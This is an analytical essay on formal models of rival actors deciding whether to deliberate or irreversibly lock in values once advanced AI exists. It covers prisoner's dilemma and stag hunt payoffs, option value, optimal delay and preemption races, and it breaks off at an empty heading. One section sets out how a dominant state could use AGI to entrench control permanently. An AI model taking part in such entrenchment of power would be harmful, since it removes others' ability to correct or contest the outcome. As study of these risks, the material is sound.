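# Deliberate or Rush: Formal Models of Competitors Facing an Irreversible Choice of Values

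## The choice between reflecting longer and acting first

An actor who faces an irreversible choice usually chooses better after more thought, but may lose the choice if a rival acts sooner. Economists have modelled this trade-off for decades in firms racing to win a patent or enter a new market. Researchers concerned with the long-run effects of artificial intelligence have since studied it too, because they think advanced AI could let a government, a company or an alliance decide irreversibly who controls most of the resources within human reach, eventually including those in space, and what those resources are used for.

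Two such actors, A and B, may each soon be able to settle how vast resources are used for a very long time, and neither is sure what it ought to want. MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, thinks everyone is similarly unsure. On this view, so much moral and factual learning lies ahead that people should act as if they had almost no idea what the best achievable futures look like, and committing to one vision today would be a great mistake. That gives A and B a reason to wait, but A knows that B could act while A is still reflecting. *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (Forethought, 2026) describes a case in which the United States and China each have an even chance of gaining an advantage big enough to take nearly everything. The loser could reflect for as long as it liked, but it would have very few resources left to act on its conclusions.

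In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord calls the patient option the "long reflection". He argues that once humanity has brought the risk of its own destruction down to a low and lasting level, it should work out what is worth doing before it does anything irreversible on a large scale. Ord suggests reflecting for centuries or more, and the EA Forum wiki entry *Long reflection* lists other writers' figures of up to a million years. Felix Stocker and Robin Hanson, critics cited in the same entry, object that reaching safety would already require irreversible decisions about space settlement, world government and human enhancement, the decisions the reflection was meant to inform. Ord also puts security before reflection, whereas A and B have to decide whether to reflect while neither is safe from the other.

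### What an actor can lock in

Lock-in is a choice of values, rules or ownership that later actors cannot reverse, or can reverse only with great difficulty. A definition by the physicist Jess Riedel, included in *What is lock-in*, requires a single highest decision-maker with stable values. *AGI and Lock-In*, which Riedel wrote with Lukas Finnveden and Carl Shulman, requires only that uncertainty about some feature of the long run fall sharply at a particular time. MacAskill's essay *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025) favours this looser definition, because a ruler who could change course but never will leaves society as stuck as one who cannot. The first definition can also cover this case if "later actors" means everyone except the ruler.

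An actor can lock in ownership, use or strategy, and any one of them without the other two.

Ownership is who holds a resource. Forethought gives the example of star systems. If defending one is far easier than seizing one, whoever settles it keeps it by default, even without having decided what to do there. This is why some proposals would divide resources now and choose their use later. Use is what the resource goes towards. A constitution that reserves half of all energy for religious worship would fix use even if the owners changed every year. Strategy is how an actor will respond to others. Two countries might build their machine armies to obey a treaty, or one country might build a system that will carry out a threat even if its builders no longer want it to. An actor can bind its strategy like this before it owns anything.

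### Why AI might make lock-in last

Rulers have long tried to entrench their values, and some have succeeded for a time. The Albigensian Crusade of 1209 to 1229 killed about 200,000 Cathars in southern France, and by 1350 their sect had vanished from Europe. The victors' own values still drifted, as values do when rulers die, heirs disagree, inventions upset the old order or foreigners invade. Forethought's essay argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can) would weaken each of these causes of change.

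A dominant state could train an AGI to understand a constitution and to want it enforced, then put that AGI in charge of the police and the army. It could store copies of the AGI in several places in case of accidents, and reload the original from time to time to check that later versions had kept the same goals. Rulers who were digital minds need not age, so they could stay in office indefinitely. Citizens designed to approve of them would not rebel. Once science had discovered nearly everything it could, no new weapon or idea would disrupt the regime.

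The control can start out temporary. A government that is secure for ten years can use that time to make itself secure for twenty, then use the twenty to make itself secure for forty. The essay calls this "lock-in escape velocity". If the essay is right, the decisive step could come well before anybody has the technology for lasting control, and those who take it might not think of it as final.

The argument depends most on its first step, that someone can give an AI a stated goal and then repeatedly confirm that it still has that goal. MacAskill is not confident that such events will happen, and guesses that the spread of possible values for the future will shrink by about a third this century. Holden Karnofsky has argued that this may be the most important century in history, but in Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”* he called lock-in a weak point of that case and described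 the original treatment of it as "pretty hand-wavy". The later *AGI and Lock-In* is much more thorough. A and B face their problem whenever the second mover cannot undo the first move within any period that either of them cares about, even if the outcome would not stay stable for billions of years.

### A game of waiting and locking in

Game theory describes a situation like this by its players, the actions open to each, and their *payoffs*, which are numbers that measure how good each combination of actions is for each player. Suppose A and B are contesting 200 units of resources, and each can either lock in now or wait and deliberate. An actor's *decision quality*, q, is the fraction of the best attainable value it gets from every unit it holds. This is 50% if it locks in now and 80% if it deliberates first. If both lock in now, or both wait, they split the resources evenly. If only one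 locks in now, it takes the *leader's share*, s, initially set at 90%.

Two actors who both wait therefore get 100 × 0.8 = 80 each, and two who both lock in get 100 × 0.5 = 50 each. An actor that locks in alone gets 180 × 0.5 = 90, and its rival gets 20 × 0.8 = 16. In each cell below, A's payoff comes first.

| | B waits | B locks in |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 80, 80 | 16, 90 |
| **A locks in** | 90, 16 | 50, 50 |

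A's *best response* is whichever action pays most given what B does. If B waits, A gets 90 by locking in and 80 by waiting. If B locks in, A gets 50 by locking in and 16 by waiting. Locking in is better both times, which makes it a *dominant* strategy, and the same goes for B. So both lock in and get 50, when both could have had 80. That outcome is the game's only *equilibrium*, a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone. (The full name is Nash equilibrium, after the mathematician John Nash.)

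This is a prisoner's dilemma. In the original story, two prisoners in separate cells each do better by confessing, whatever the other does, but if both confess, they end up worse off than if both had kept quiet. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997), only the ranking of the four payoffs defines the game. For both A and B, the ranking from best to worst is locking in alone, waiting together, locking in together, and waiting alone.

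If the leader's share falls to 75% and nothing else changes, locking in alone yields 75, less than the 80 from waiting together, so a player whose rival waits does best to wait. Waiting alone yields 40, less than the 50 from locking in together, so a player whose rival locks in still does best to lock in. The game therefore has two equilibria, one where both wait and one where both lock in, and both players prefer the first. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a passage in Rousseau. Two hunters can bring down a stag together, but either can leave to catch a hare alone, and a hunter left waiting for the stag gets nothing.

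A's decision now depends on how likely A thinks B is to wait. If A thinks B is equally likely to wait or lock in, A expects 60 from waiting and 62.5 from locking in, so A locks in. Waiting is better only if A thinks B is more than two-thirds likely to wait. An equilibrium is *risk-dominant* if its action is the better choice at even odds, so here the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one in which both lock in. If the leader's share is 70%, the threshold for waiting falls from two-thirds to one-sixth.

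When an actor that locks in alone gets 60% of the resources, it holds 120 units and its waiting rival holds 80. The rival uses those 80 units well enough to get a value of 64, compared with the 50 it would get by locking in too. Waiting is dominant, so A doesn't need to know anything about B.

| Leader's share | Lock in alone | Both wait | Both lock in | Wait alone | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
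| 90% | 90 | 80 | 50 | 16 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 75% | 75 | 80 | 50 | 40 | Stag hunt |
| 60% | 60 | 80 | 50 | 64 | Waiting is dominant |

Let s be the leader's share of resources, q(0) decision quality now, and q(t) decision quality after deliberating for time t. Against a rival who waits, locking in is better if s × q(0) > q(t)/2. Against a rival who locks in, it is better if q(0)/2 > (1 − s) × q(t). With qualities of 0.5 and 0.8, the game is a prisoner's dilemma when s is above 0.8 and a stag hunt when s is between 0.6875 and 0.8. Below 0.6875, waiting is better whatever the rival does. If deliberation more than doubles decision quality, the prisoner's dilemma cannot arise for any value of s, because using half the resources after deliberating is then worth more than using all of them now.

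To get A and B to wait in the stag hunt, it is enough to convince each that the other will. In the prisoner's dilemma that assurance doesn't help, because A locks in even when B waits. Some critics, including Robert Sugden and Ken Binmore, regard the dilemma as a poor model of cooperation because the cooperative outcome is not an equilibrium, so the game poses a problem with no solution. The payoffs have to change before assurance can work. In the 90% game, a penalty of more than 10 for locking in alone would turn the dilemma into a stag hunt.

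### Delay, disaster and empty threats

The tables don't reduce payoffs for delay. *Discounting* is one way to do so. At a rate r per year, a payoff t years away counts for e^(−rt) of its full value. Part of an economist's discount rate reflects that money is more useful early. Another part, pure time preference, counts things for less merely because they come later. Ord rejects pure time preference in the Future of Life Institute interview *The Precipice*. At 1% a year, it would make an older brother's life matter more than a younger brother's, and an event 10,000 years away would count about 22,000 times as much as the same event 11,000 years away.

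Reflecting longer also leaves more time for disaster to strike. A *hazard rate* is the probability per unit of time that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet. If the rate h is constant, the chance of getting through t years is e^(−ht). At 0.1% a year, that is about 90% for one century and roughly one in 22,000 for a hundred centuries. This is why *What is existential security* argues that a risk has to keep falling, since even a very low risk practically guarantees eventual catastrophe if it stays steady. The survival formula has the same form as the one for discounting at a constant rate. Nash noted in the early 1950s that a fixed chance of a game's ending is equivalent to a fixed discount rate, so an actor with no time preference may still have to discount.

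Even a small risk of disaster can turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. In the stag hunt with a leader's share of 75%, waiting together is worth 80 and locking in alone is worth 75. If deliberation lasts a century, and a disaster with a hazard rate of 0.1% a year would wipe out whatever a waiting actor stood to gain, the value of waiting together falls to about 72. If locking in removes the danger, locking in alone is still worth 75, which is now more than waiting together.

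The tables also have both players move at once. When they move in turn, an equilibrium can rest on a threat that nobody would carry out. *Games Through Time*, a tutorial, gives the standard example. A newcomer considers entering a market, and the incumbent threatens a price war. If the newcomer believes the threat, it stays out, and this is an equilibrium because neither side gains by deviating. But if the newcomer did enter, the incumbent would give way, since it would get 1 by doing so and −1 by fighting. Saylor Academy's *Tackling Multi-person Games* recounts that Reinhard Selten proposed a stricter test in 1965. An equilibrium is *subgame perfect* if no player would gain by deviating after any possible history, including histories that never occur. The usual way to find one is to reason backwards from the last move.

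Suppose B warns that it will wreck the disputed resources if A seizes 90% of them. Once A has done so, B does better to keep its 10%, so the warning fails Selten's test of credibility. The warning passes if B has already handed the decision to a machine that will not reconsider, so locking in a strategy can matter as much as locking in ownership. Whether a binding promise to wait helps depends on how much the other side could get by seizing first. If A could visibly bind itself to wait in the 75% game, B would wait too, because it would get 80 rather than 75. In the 90% game, B would seize its 90, and A, anticipating this, would never bind itself.

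### Where the payoffs come from

These conclusions follow deductively from the payoffs and the assumption that players choose best responses, but a real government or company may not have those payoffs. In *A Brief Introduction to the Basics of Game Theory*, Jackson warns that the analysis presumes the payoffs include everything relevant, and advises testing how far the results change with the estimates, since other players' payoffs are often harder to judge than one's own. In the 90% game, for example, if A and B each value a unit of the other's payoff at a fifth of a unit of their own, waiting together scores 96 and locking in alone scores 93.2. This turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, although the resources and technology are unchanged.

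People may also fail to play the equilibrium even when they know the payoffs. In 1950 Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation had two colleagues play a prisoner's dilemma a hundred times, and they did not always defect. Nash replied that a hundred linked rounds are a different game from a single round, and that the result did not settle what would be rational in a single round. A choice that locks in the future is closer to the single-round game.

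For A and B, the disputed numbers are the leader's share and the gain from deliberation, and nobody has measured either. The share depends largely on whether future weapons favour attack or defence. The gain depends on whether an actor that waits really uses the time to think. Forethought's essay suggests that a dictator probably wouldn't, because a dictator never has to hear an opposing argument. If q(t) is barely above q(0), both boundaries approach one half, so almost any advantage to the leader produces a prisoner's dilemma.

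## A single actor with no rival: how long to wait

Without B, A can deliberate without fear that someone else will act first. Waiting still has drawbacks, because resources become unreachable and disasters can strike while A decides.

Suppose two value systems are equally likely to be right, and resources devoted to the wrong one are worth nothing. If A picks one today, it gets 0.5 on average, where 1 is the value of devoting all its resources to the right system. If A waits one period, it will pick the right system 90% of the time but lose a fraction c of its resources. Waiting then yields 0.9 × (1 − c) on average, which is more than 0.5 if c is below about 0.44, so A should wait if doing so would lose it less than about 44% of its resources.

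The limit is lower if mistakes do less harm. If the wrong values are worth half as much as the right ones, choosing now yields 0.75 and waiting yields 0.95 × (1 − c), so A should accept a loss of at most 21% from waiting.

### Where the option value comes from

Economists first worked out how long to wait for decisions about land. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, quoted a complaint that studies of pollution damage had treated a matter of chance as certain. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates their model. The owner of a tract of land can develop it now, later or never, and cannot undo development. Before the second decision, the owner learns how much the land will be worth if developed and if preserved.

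An analyst who works only with averages asks which use is better on average. But an owner who preserves the land today can pick whichever use turns out better. If D and P are the later benefits of development and preservation, and E means the average over what might happen, the gain from being able to respond is

E[max(D, P)] − max(E[D], E[P]).

This is never negative, since choosing the best option after learning more is at least as good as choosing the option that looks best beforehand. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, studied a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forest. Henry proved that planners who replace uncertain quantities with their averages make irreversible decisions too often, even if they are indifferent to risk.

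*Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (Pindyck, 1990) gives the example of a factory that costs $800 and makes one widget a year forever. Widgets sell for $100 today, and next year the price will move permanently to $150 or $50 with equal probability. At a 10% discount rate, building today is worth $300 after costs. Waiting a year and building only if the price rises is worth $386, so the firm should wait, even though building today would be profitable on average.

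The $86 difference is a net figure. If the firm waited a year and learned nothing, its $300 would shrink to $273, so learning adds about $113 and delay costs about $27. *On option values in environmental and resource economics* (Traeger 2014) distinguishes two option values that Fisher treats as equivalent. The one in the environmental literature measures what learning is worth to someone who has already waited (here about $113), and the one in the investment literature measures the net value of waiting (here $86). A needs the net value. With c at 10%, learning about the two value systems adds 0.36 and delay subtracts 0.05, which leaves 0.31.

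The case for holding back is clearest when the choice is all or nothing. If an actor can commit part of its resources, expecting to learn more won't always lead it to commit less. According to *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, expecting to learn reduces commitment in more cases than economists had recognised, but not for decision makers who are very unwilling to shift consumption between periods.

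### A threshold for acting

In Pindyck's example all the news comes at once. McDonald and Siegel (1986), in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, let it arrive continuously. The value V of a project changes by random percentages, with an expected growth rate α and a variance σ² per year. The investor can pay a fixed cost F at any time to get the project, and can never recover the money. With a discount rate ρ, the best rule is to invest when V first reaches

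F × b/(b − 1),

where b is the solution greater than 1 of ½σ²b(b − 1) + αb = ρ.

If the project has no expected growth and its variance equals the discount rate, b is 2, so the investor should wait until benefits are twice the cost. In the 1982 working-paper version, McDonald and Siegel illustrate this with a discount rate of 2% and a variance of 0.02, half their figure for the stock market. More uncertainty raises the threshold, because the investor profits from good surprises and can walk away after bad ones. Avinash Dixit and Pindyck set out the wider theory in their 1994 book *Investment Under Uncertainty*.

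A constant risk of disaster acts like extra discounting in the working paper too. In the example above, a 3% annual risk that the project becomes worthless lowers the threshold from 2 to 1.56 times the cost.

Under this rule, A would act once the case for one use of the resources was strong enough, however long that took, so A could not know in advance when it would act.

### The best date when quality rises steadily

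A can name a date if it knows how fast deliberation improves its choices on average. Suppose its decision quality is q(t) = 1 − e^(−kt). A starts out knowing nothing, and at k = 1 per century it closes about 63% of the remaining gap to perfection every hundred years. Suppose also that the value of its resources falls at a constant rate d. A then wants to maximise

q(t) × e^(−dt).

It should keep deliberating while quality is growing faster, in percentage terms, than resources are shrinking. The two rates are equal at

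t* = (1/k) ln(1 + k/d).

With k = 1 per century and a discount rate of 1% a year, the best wait is about 70 years. By then A's decision quality is 50%, and discounting has halved the value of whatever A achieves.

An actor that already knows something should wait less. If quality starts at q(0) and the gap closes at the same rate k, the best wait is (1/k) ln[(1 − q(0)) × (1 + k/d)], or zero if that is negative. If A starts at 50% and the discount rate is 1% a year, it should not wait at all, because its resources would lose value at least as fast as its choices improved.

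### How much the universe charges for delay

A discount rate is partly a matter of taste, but delay also causes physical losses. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) estimates them for the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxy clusters that includes the Milky Way and contains roughly 10¹³ stars. If each star could support ten billion people, every second of delay in settling the supercluster would forfeit more than ten trillion potential lives. If civilisation used the stars to power computers that simulated human minds, the loss would be about 10²⁹ potential lives a second.

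Bostrom concluded against haste, even though these numbers seem to favour it. Galaxies last for billions of years, so even a long delay wastes only a small part of what they offer. For someone who wants to maximise total wellbeing, cutting the risk of existential catastrophe by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than 10 million years.

Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calculated what share of the reachable universe would be lost to cosmic expansion during a delay. About 20 billion galaxies are still close enough for something sent from Earth to reach, and about three move out of reach each year. The reachable volume shrinks by roughly one part in five billion a year, so waiting a million years would lose 0.02% of the galaxies, and waiting a billion years about 20%. Ord points out that improving what civilisation achieved in each galaxy by one part in five billion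 would make up for a year's delay. The figures assume that cosmic expansion will keep accelerating, as the most widely accepted model predicts.

One part in five billion a year is two parts in 100 million a century. If that is A's only loss and k is 1 per century, the best wait is about 17.7 centuries. If the loss were 50% higher, at three parts in 100 million a century, A should act only about 40 years sooner. Decision quality is already above 99% after five centuries, so the remaining twelve or thirteen centuries add less than one percentage point. The extra wait is worthwhile only because the loss over those centuries is even smaller than that gain.

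Losses closer to home change the answer far more, as the formula shows for k = 1 per century:

| Loss from waiting | Best wait, starting from 0% quality | Best wait, starting from 50% quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1% a year | 70 years | None |
| 0.1% a year | 240 years | 170 years |
| 0.01% a year | 460 years | 390 years |
| Receding galaxies only | 1,770 years | 1,700 years |

### When people alive now pay for the delay

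Someone who cares mainly about people alive today faces a much higher loss rate, because those people die while A deliberates. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) analyses this case for AI that far exceeds human intelligence. People now have about 40 years left on average. If a successful launch brought medicine that kept everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. If the only choice were launching now or never, launching would raise life expectancy as long as the chance that it killed everyone was below 97%. If success added only 20 years, that chance would have to be below about 33%.

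Bostrom notes that this probability can also be read as the expected share of humanity that dies. Read that way, the rule would permit killing 96% of people today so that the rest could live for 1,400 years. Hardly anyone would accept that, so life expectancy can't be the only thing that matters.

In the timing version, the danger falls as safety research advances. Let p₀ be the chance of catastrophe today, r the rate at which research reduces it, and m₀ and m₁ the death rates before and after a successful launch. The best delay is

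t* = (1/r) ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)].

If p₀ is 1 and m₁ is 0, this is the formula for A's best wait, with r in place of k and m₀ in place of d. If the danger starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, the best delay is about nine years, compared with about eight months if the danger starts at 20%. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) had earlier found that a gamble with a risk of a few percent could be rational for humanity, and that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept even more risk.

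At the same death rate, 2.5% a year, A would have little time for moral reflection. With k at 1 per century, A should wait about 34 years if it starts out knowing nothing, and act at once if it starts at 50%.

Bostrom also considers learning that comes in bursts. Researchers may make much faster progress on safety once they can study the finished system, so the best plan is often to finish it quickly and then pause for months or a few years. If they can also test the system, then like McDonald and Siegel's investor, they need a policy for responding to the results rather than a fixed date.

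In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström calls this an argument for accelerating AI and finds that position abhorrent in present circumstances. In the post introducing *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom advises readers not to fixate on the numbers and stresses that the analysis leaves out other important factors. The 2003 argument for patience rested on one of these factors, the interests of future generations.

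### Whether A would use the time well

All of this assumes that deliberation improves A's choice. The widget firm will see next year's price, but A may never find out which value system was right, so it could become more confident without becoming more accurate. Suppose A gives up 30% of its resources to deliberate and ends up believing it is 90% likely to be right. It then expects 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63. If it is right only 60% of the time, it gets 0.42 on average, less than the 0.5 it could have expected by choosing at the start.

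How much a ceiling on decision quality matters depends on what A loses by waiting. Suppose A starts at 50% and deliberation can never raise decision quality above 60%. If A loses only the galaxies that recede out of reach, it should still wait about 16 centuries. If it loses 0.1% a year, the ceiling shortens the best wait from 170 years to about 60.

Deliberation could also make A's values worse. Suppose it is equally likely to raise decision quality from 50% to 70% or to lower it to 30%. If A can recognise the bad result, it can go back to its original choice and average 60%. If it can't, it averages 50%, no better than if it hadn't deliberated. So the option to deliberate is worth something only if A can tell when its thinking has gone wrong.

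Values may also drift for reasons that have nothing to do with reflection. Ord warns that a civilisation could change so much over billions of years that it no longer pursued its original aims, and is unsure whether this would generally be for better or worse. A 1% chance per century of drifting irretrievably into values that are worthless by A's present standards counts like any other risk of loss, and it cuts the best wait from 1,770 years to about 460. But successful deliberation would also change A's values, so to guard against drift, A would need a way to tell the two kinds of change apart without freezing its current views.

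Disasters are a reason not to wait only to the extent that acting would prevent them. The difference between m₀ and m₁ in Bostrom's formula represents this. If a launch would leave the death rate unchanged and life no better, people would lose nothing by waiting for a safer one. A might also be able to reduce the danger without locking anything in, for example by building better defences against pandemics, which would give it more time to deliberate.

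Finally, A might never stop waiting. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who resolves to get into cold water and then, at the edge, keeps putting it off. The same can happen without weakness of will if each generation of decision makers is young and healthy enough to prefer a few more decades of delay. Competitors would probably end the delay, so Bostrom worries about it most when one actor is dominant, as A is here.

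## Two rivals who each want to move just before the other

Once B is back, A can no longer choose a date just by weighing the benefits of more deliberation against the losses from delay. If B can guess A's date, B can lock in slightly earlier, and A can do the same to B. Acting earlier than one would like to get ahead of a rival is called *preemption*. Economists have analyzed it among firms deciding when to adopt a new technology.

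### Firms adopting a new technology

*On the diffusion of new technology* (Reinganum, 1981) models two identical firms that can each adopt a cost-cutting innovation. The cost of adopting falls over time, but a firm that adopts first profits at its rival's expense. Reinganum assumes that each firm commits to an adoption date at the outset. In equilibrium, the firms adopt at different dates despite being identical.

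Fudenberg and Tirole (1985), in *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology*, let the firms watch each other and change their plans at any moment. Suppose firm 1 plans to adopt in year 15 and firm 2 in year 26. If both dates are fixed, firm 2 gains little by moving to year 14, because firm 1 will still adopt a year later. But if firm 1 can respond, it will wait until the cost has fallen much further, because it would now have to share the market. Steg (2015), in *Preemptive Investment under Uncertainty*, identifies this power to deter the other firm as the reason for preemption.

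Steg plots the payoffs for two sets of numbers. In the first, scaled here to dollars, the technology costs $100 million today, and its cost falls by 8% a year. A firm earns nothing until it adopts. A lone adopter earns $3 million a year, two adopters earn $1.2 million each, and the interest rate is 2%. Once one firm has adopted, the other does best to wait until year 26.5, for a payoff worth $28.3 million today. A firm certain to go first would adopt in year 15, for a payoff worth $35.8 million today.

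Each firm would rather have the $35.8 million. If one plans to adopt in year 15, the other does better to adopt just before, which gives the first a reason to move earlier still, and so on. The undercutting stops at year 7.2, when adoption is still so expensive that the leader's payoff is $28.3 million, the same as the follower's. Before then, each firm would rather let the other go first. So one firm adopts in year 7.2 and the other in year 26.5, with equal payoffs, which Fudenberg and Tirole call *rent equalization*. Adopting too early cancels the whole advantage of going first, which is a case of *rent dissipation*.

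The theory does not determine which firm leads. Smirnov and Wait (2013), in *Innovation in a generalized timing game*, assume a coin toss if both try to move at the same instant. Fudenberg and Tirole also found that payoffs need not be equal when there are more than two firms.

### The same race between A and B

As an illustration, let decision quality be q(t) = 1 − e^(−t), and suppose resources never shrink, so either actor would deliberate indefinitely if alone. An actor that locks in first, at time t, gets s × q(t), where s is the leader's share. The other can then no longer be preempted, so it deliberates fully and gets 1 − s. If both deliberate fully before deciding, each gets 0.5.

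Suppose s is 0.8 and both intend to wait. At t = 0.98, decision quality reaches 62.5%, and from then on A would get more than 0.5 by locking in alone. B can foresee this and lock in before A does, and A can foresee that too. The undercutting stops when

s × q(t) = 1 − s, which gives t = ln[s/(2s − 1)].

For s = 0.8, this is t = 0.29. The leader then uses 80% of the resources at 25% quality, and the follower eventually uses the other 20% at 100% quality, so each gets 0.2.

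| Leader's share | Time of lock-in | Leader's decision quality | Payoff to each | Total value lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.12 | 11% | 0.1 | 80% |
| 80% | 0.29 | 25% | 0.2 | 60% |
| 60% | 1.10 | 67% | 0.4 | 20% |
| 50% or less | No rush | – | 0.5 | None |

The fraction of value lost equals the gap between the leader's share and the follower's. If the leader's share is 80% and the follower's is 20%, the race destroys 60% of what the two could have had. The leader ends up no better off than the follower, so even a rival sure of winning the race would have gained from preventing it.

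Diminishing returns slow the rush. Suppose each actor's utility is the square root of its share multiplied by its decision quality, so that four times the resources are worth only twice as much. With s = 0.8, leading and following then give equal payoffs at 50% quality instead of 25%, and lock-in moves from t = 0.29 to t = 0.69. Each actor gets 0.45, compared with 0.71 if both had waited. As long as 80% of the resources is worth more than 20%, leading beats following at some imperfect level of quality. The rush would end only if an actor with the smaller share already had everything it could use.

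Both actors start out knowing nothing in this example, so a very early lock-in is worthless. If they started at 50% quality, as in the game in the first section, leading would be better than following from the first moment whenever the leader's share was above two-thirds. With s = 0.8, the faster actor would get 0.4 and the slower one 0.2, or 0.25 each if they tied. Payoffs are equal only if the race begins before leading is better than following.

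### When both can wait

Joint delay is an equilibrium if leading at any earlier date gives a firm no higher payoff than deciding late together. Steg's second set of numbers meets this condition. Each firm now earns $0.6 million a year before anyone adopts and loses that income if its rival adopts first, while a lone adopter earns $2.2 million instead of $3 million. A leader gets at most $41.0 million, by adopting in year 22.9, while each firm gets $41.9 million if both adopt in year 35.2.

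Neither firm gains by adopting just before year 35.2, because adoption is so cheap after year 26.5 that the other would follow immediately, leaving the leader no time alone in the market. A firm could have the market to itself only by adopting earlier, when the technology still costs too much to make that worthwhile.

In the example with A and B, the leader's advantage never runs out like this. If s stays above 0.5, an actor that has nearly finished deliberating can always get almost s by locking in, compared with 0.5 from waiting. But the leader's share might fall over time, perhaps because both sides build better defences. Suppose it starts at 80% and approaches 50%, following s(t) = 0.5 + 0.3e^(−at). If a is at least 1, the leader's advantage fades at least as fast as the remaining gains from deliberation, so locking in alone never yields more than 0.5 and joint delay is an equilibrium.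 If a is 0.5, locking in alone yields more than waiting from about t = 1.5, and undercutting brings lock-in forward to t = 0.43.

Even when joint delay is an equilibrium, rushing can be one too. With a = 1, A and B may both wait and get 0.5 each, or one may lock in at t = 1.10 because it expects the other to, leaving each with 0.4. Steg's second pair of firms could likewise race, with one adopting in year 13 and each getting about $35 million. These games resemble a stag hunt played over time.

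Fudenberg and Tirole argue that players would settle on whichever equilibrium is better for both. That is plausible for two firms that know each other well, but less so for A and B, because a player with serious doubts about its rival can do better by locking in, as in the stag hunt.

### When the value of the prize is uncertain

McDonald and Siegel's lone investor could wait for better news, but an investor with a rival may lose the prize while waiting. Grenadier studied this trade-off in property development in 1996. According to *Strategic Investment under Uncertainty with First- and Second-mover Advantages*, the firms in Grenadier's model wait if the option value of waiting outweighs the advantage of going first, and otherwise rush. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, says that a 2003 model by Huisman and Kort analyses the same trade-off in winner-takes-all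 races.

*Strategic Delay in a Real Options Model of R&D Competition* (Weeds 2002) studies two firms that want the same patent. Both can see the patent's value, which rises and falls at random. A firm pays to start research and then has a constant chance per unit of time of making the discovery, so the first to start may still lose.

The 1999 version of Weeds's paper gives numerical examples, in which values are multiples of the cost of setting up a project:

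| Patent value at which research starts | Volatility 15% | Volatility 30% |
|---|---|---|
| One firm with no rival | 5.20 | 8.12 |
| Two firms racing: first to start | 3.48 | 4.11 |
| Two firms racing: second to start | 5.25 | 6.48 |
| Two firms waiting together | 6.80 | 10.6 |
| Is waiting together an equilibrium? | No | Yes |

At the lower volatility the firms race, and the first starts research well before a lone firm would. Doubling the volatility makes joint delay an equilibrium, and both firms may then wait longer than a lone firm would. Once one firm starts, waiting becomes riskier for the other, because the leader may make the discovery first. The other firm therefore responds sooner, which shortens the leader's head start. Each firm holds back for fear of setting off a race, and Weeds compares them to long-distance runners who stay in a pack until one sprints.

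In the 2000 version, Weeds shows that two fully cooperating firms would do better than joint delay by starting one project earlier and the other later. Fear of a race can therefore delay the first project too long.

A fall in the patent's value can also start a race. Suppose volatility is 15% and the patent is worth 6 when the game begins. If the value rises to 6.80, both firms start at the point that is best for them jointly. If it falls to 5.25, both start immediately, because at any lower value the second firm would wait before following, which would give the first an advantage that both want. Steg found that many earlier papers on uncertain prizes had incomplete equilibrium arguments, and that some had missed this kind of risk from waiting.

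It is unclear how much of this carries over to A and B. Weeds's two firms watch the same public number, so they get good and bad news at the same time, whereas A and B are unsure what they should want, and an argument that persuades A may not persuade B.

### When rivals cannot see each other's progress

*Preemption Games with Private Information* (Hopenhayn and Squintani, 2011) models two players who each work on an invention that improves by random amounts at random times. Neither can see how good the other's invention is. Either can end the game by patenting what it has, which leaves the other with less.

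Each player stops once its invention is good enough, and its standard falls over time. At the start, A knows that B has had little time to make progress, so A can hold out for a better invention. As time passes, A has more reason to think that one further improvement would make B stop, so A settles for less.

When progress is public, fear of being beaten immediately lowers both rivals' standards. A is willing to stop with a mediocre invention because B might, which makes B willing to stop with a worse one. Under Hopenhayn and Squintani's conditions, the game with public progress always ends sooner, on average, than the time players would need to reach even the lowest standard they set when progress is secret. Secrecy therefore lengthens the game, but the players still stop earlier than they would as a team sharing the proceeds, at least when the loser's payoff does not depend on how good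 the winner's invention is.

A larger prize for the winner can make rivals wait longer. Stronger patents raise the value of patenting today, but they also raise the value of improving the invention first. When research is expensive compared with developing the finished invention, the second effect can be larger, and firms then patent later.

If A and B were in a game like this, publishing each one's progress could make both lock in their values sooner. But the players in Hopenhayn and Squintani's model know the true odds that a rival has made progress. An actor that habitually overestimated its rival's progress would hurry needlessly, and seeing the real progress might slow it down.

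### When going second is better

An actor that moves second can sometimes learn from the first. If B had settled some star systems under one set of values, A could watch how that turned out before committing. With s = 0.8 this would hardly matter, since A could get at most 0.2 however much it learned. If the first mover gains little or no extra territory, what the second mover learns may be worth more than going first.

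Each side then hopes that the other will go first, a situation game theorists call a *war of attrition*. In *Strategic Real Option Exercising and Second-mover Advantage*, Dai, Jiang and Wang (2022) found that firms in this position enter a market too late.

Suppose A and B have finished deliberating and lose 1% of their resources' value each year they wait. The first to act gets 0.4 and the second gets 0.6, because the second can copy what worked. In the symmetric equilibrium, each acts at random, at a rate that leaves the other indifferent between acting now and waiting a little longer. That rate is 0.01 × 0.4/(0.6 − 0.4), or 2% a year. Their combined rate is 4%, so on average 25 years pass before anyone acts. Each actor expects 0.4, the same as it could have had by going first on the first day. The losses from delay cancel the whole advantage of going second, as haste cancelled the advantage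 of going first in the earlier race.

Some second-mover games have no such stalemate. Smirnov and Wait review models in which product quality improves with time. In one type of equilibrium in these models, the follower earns more than the leader, and the leader does not waste its profit on early entry.

### Two AI companies deciding when to release

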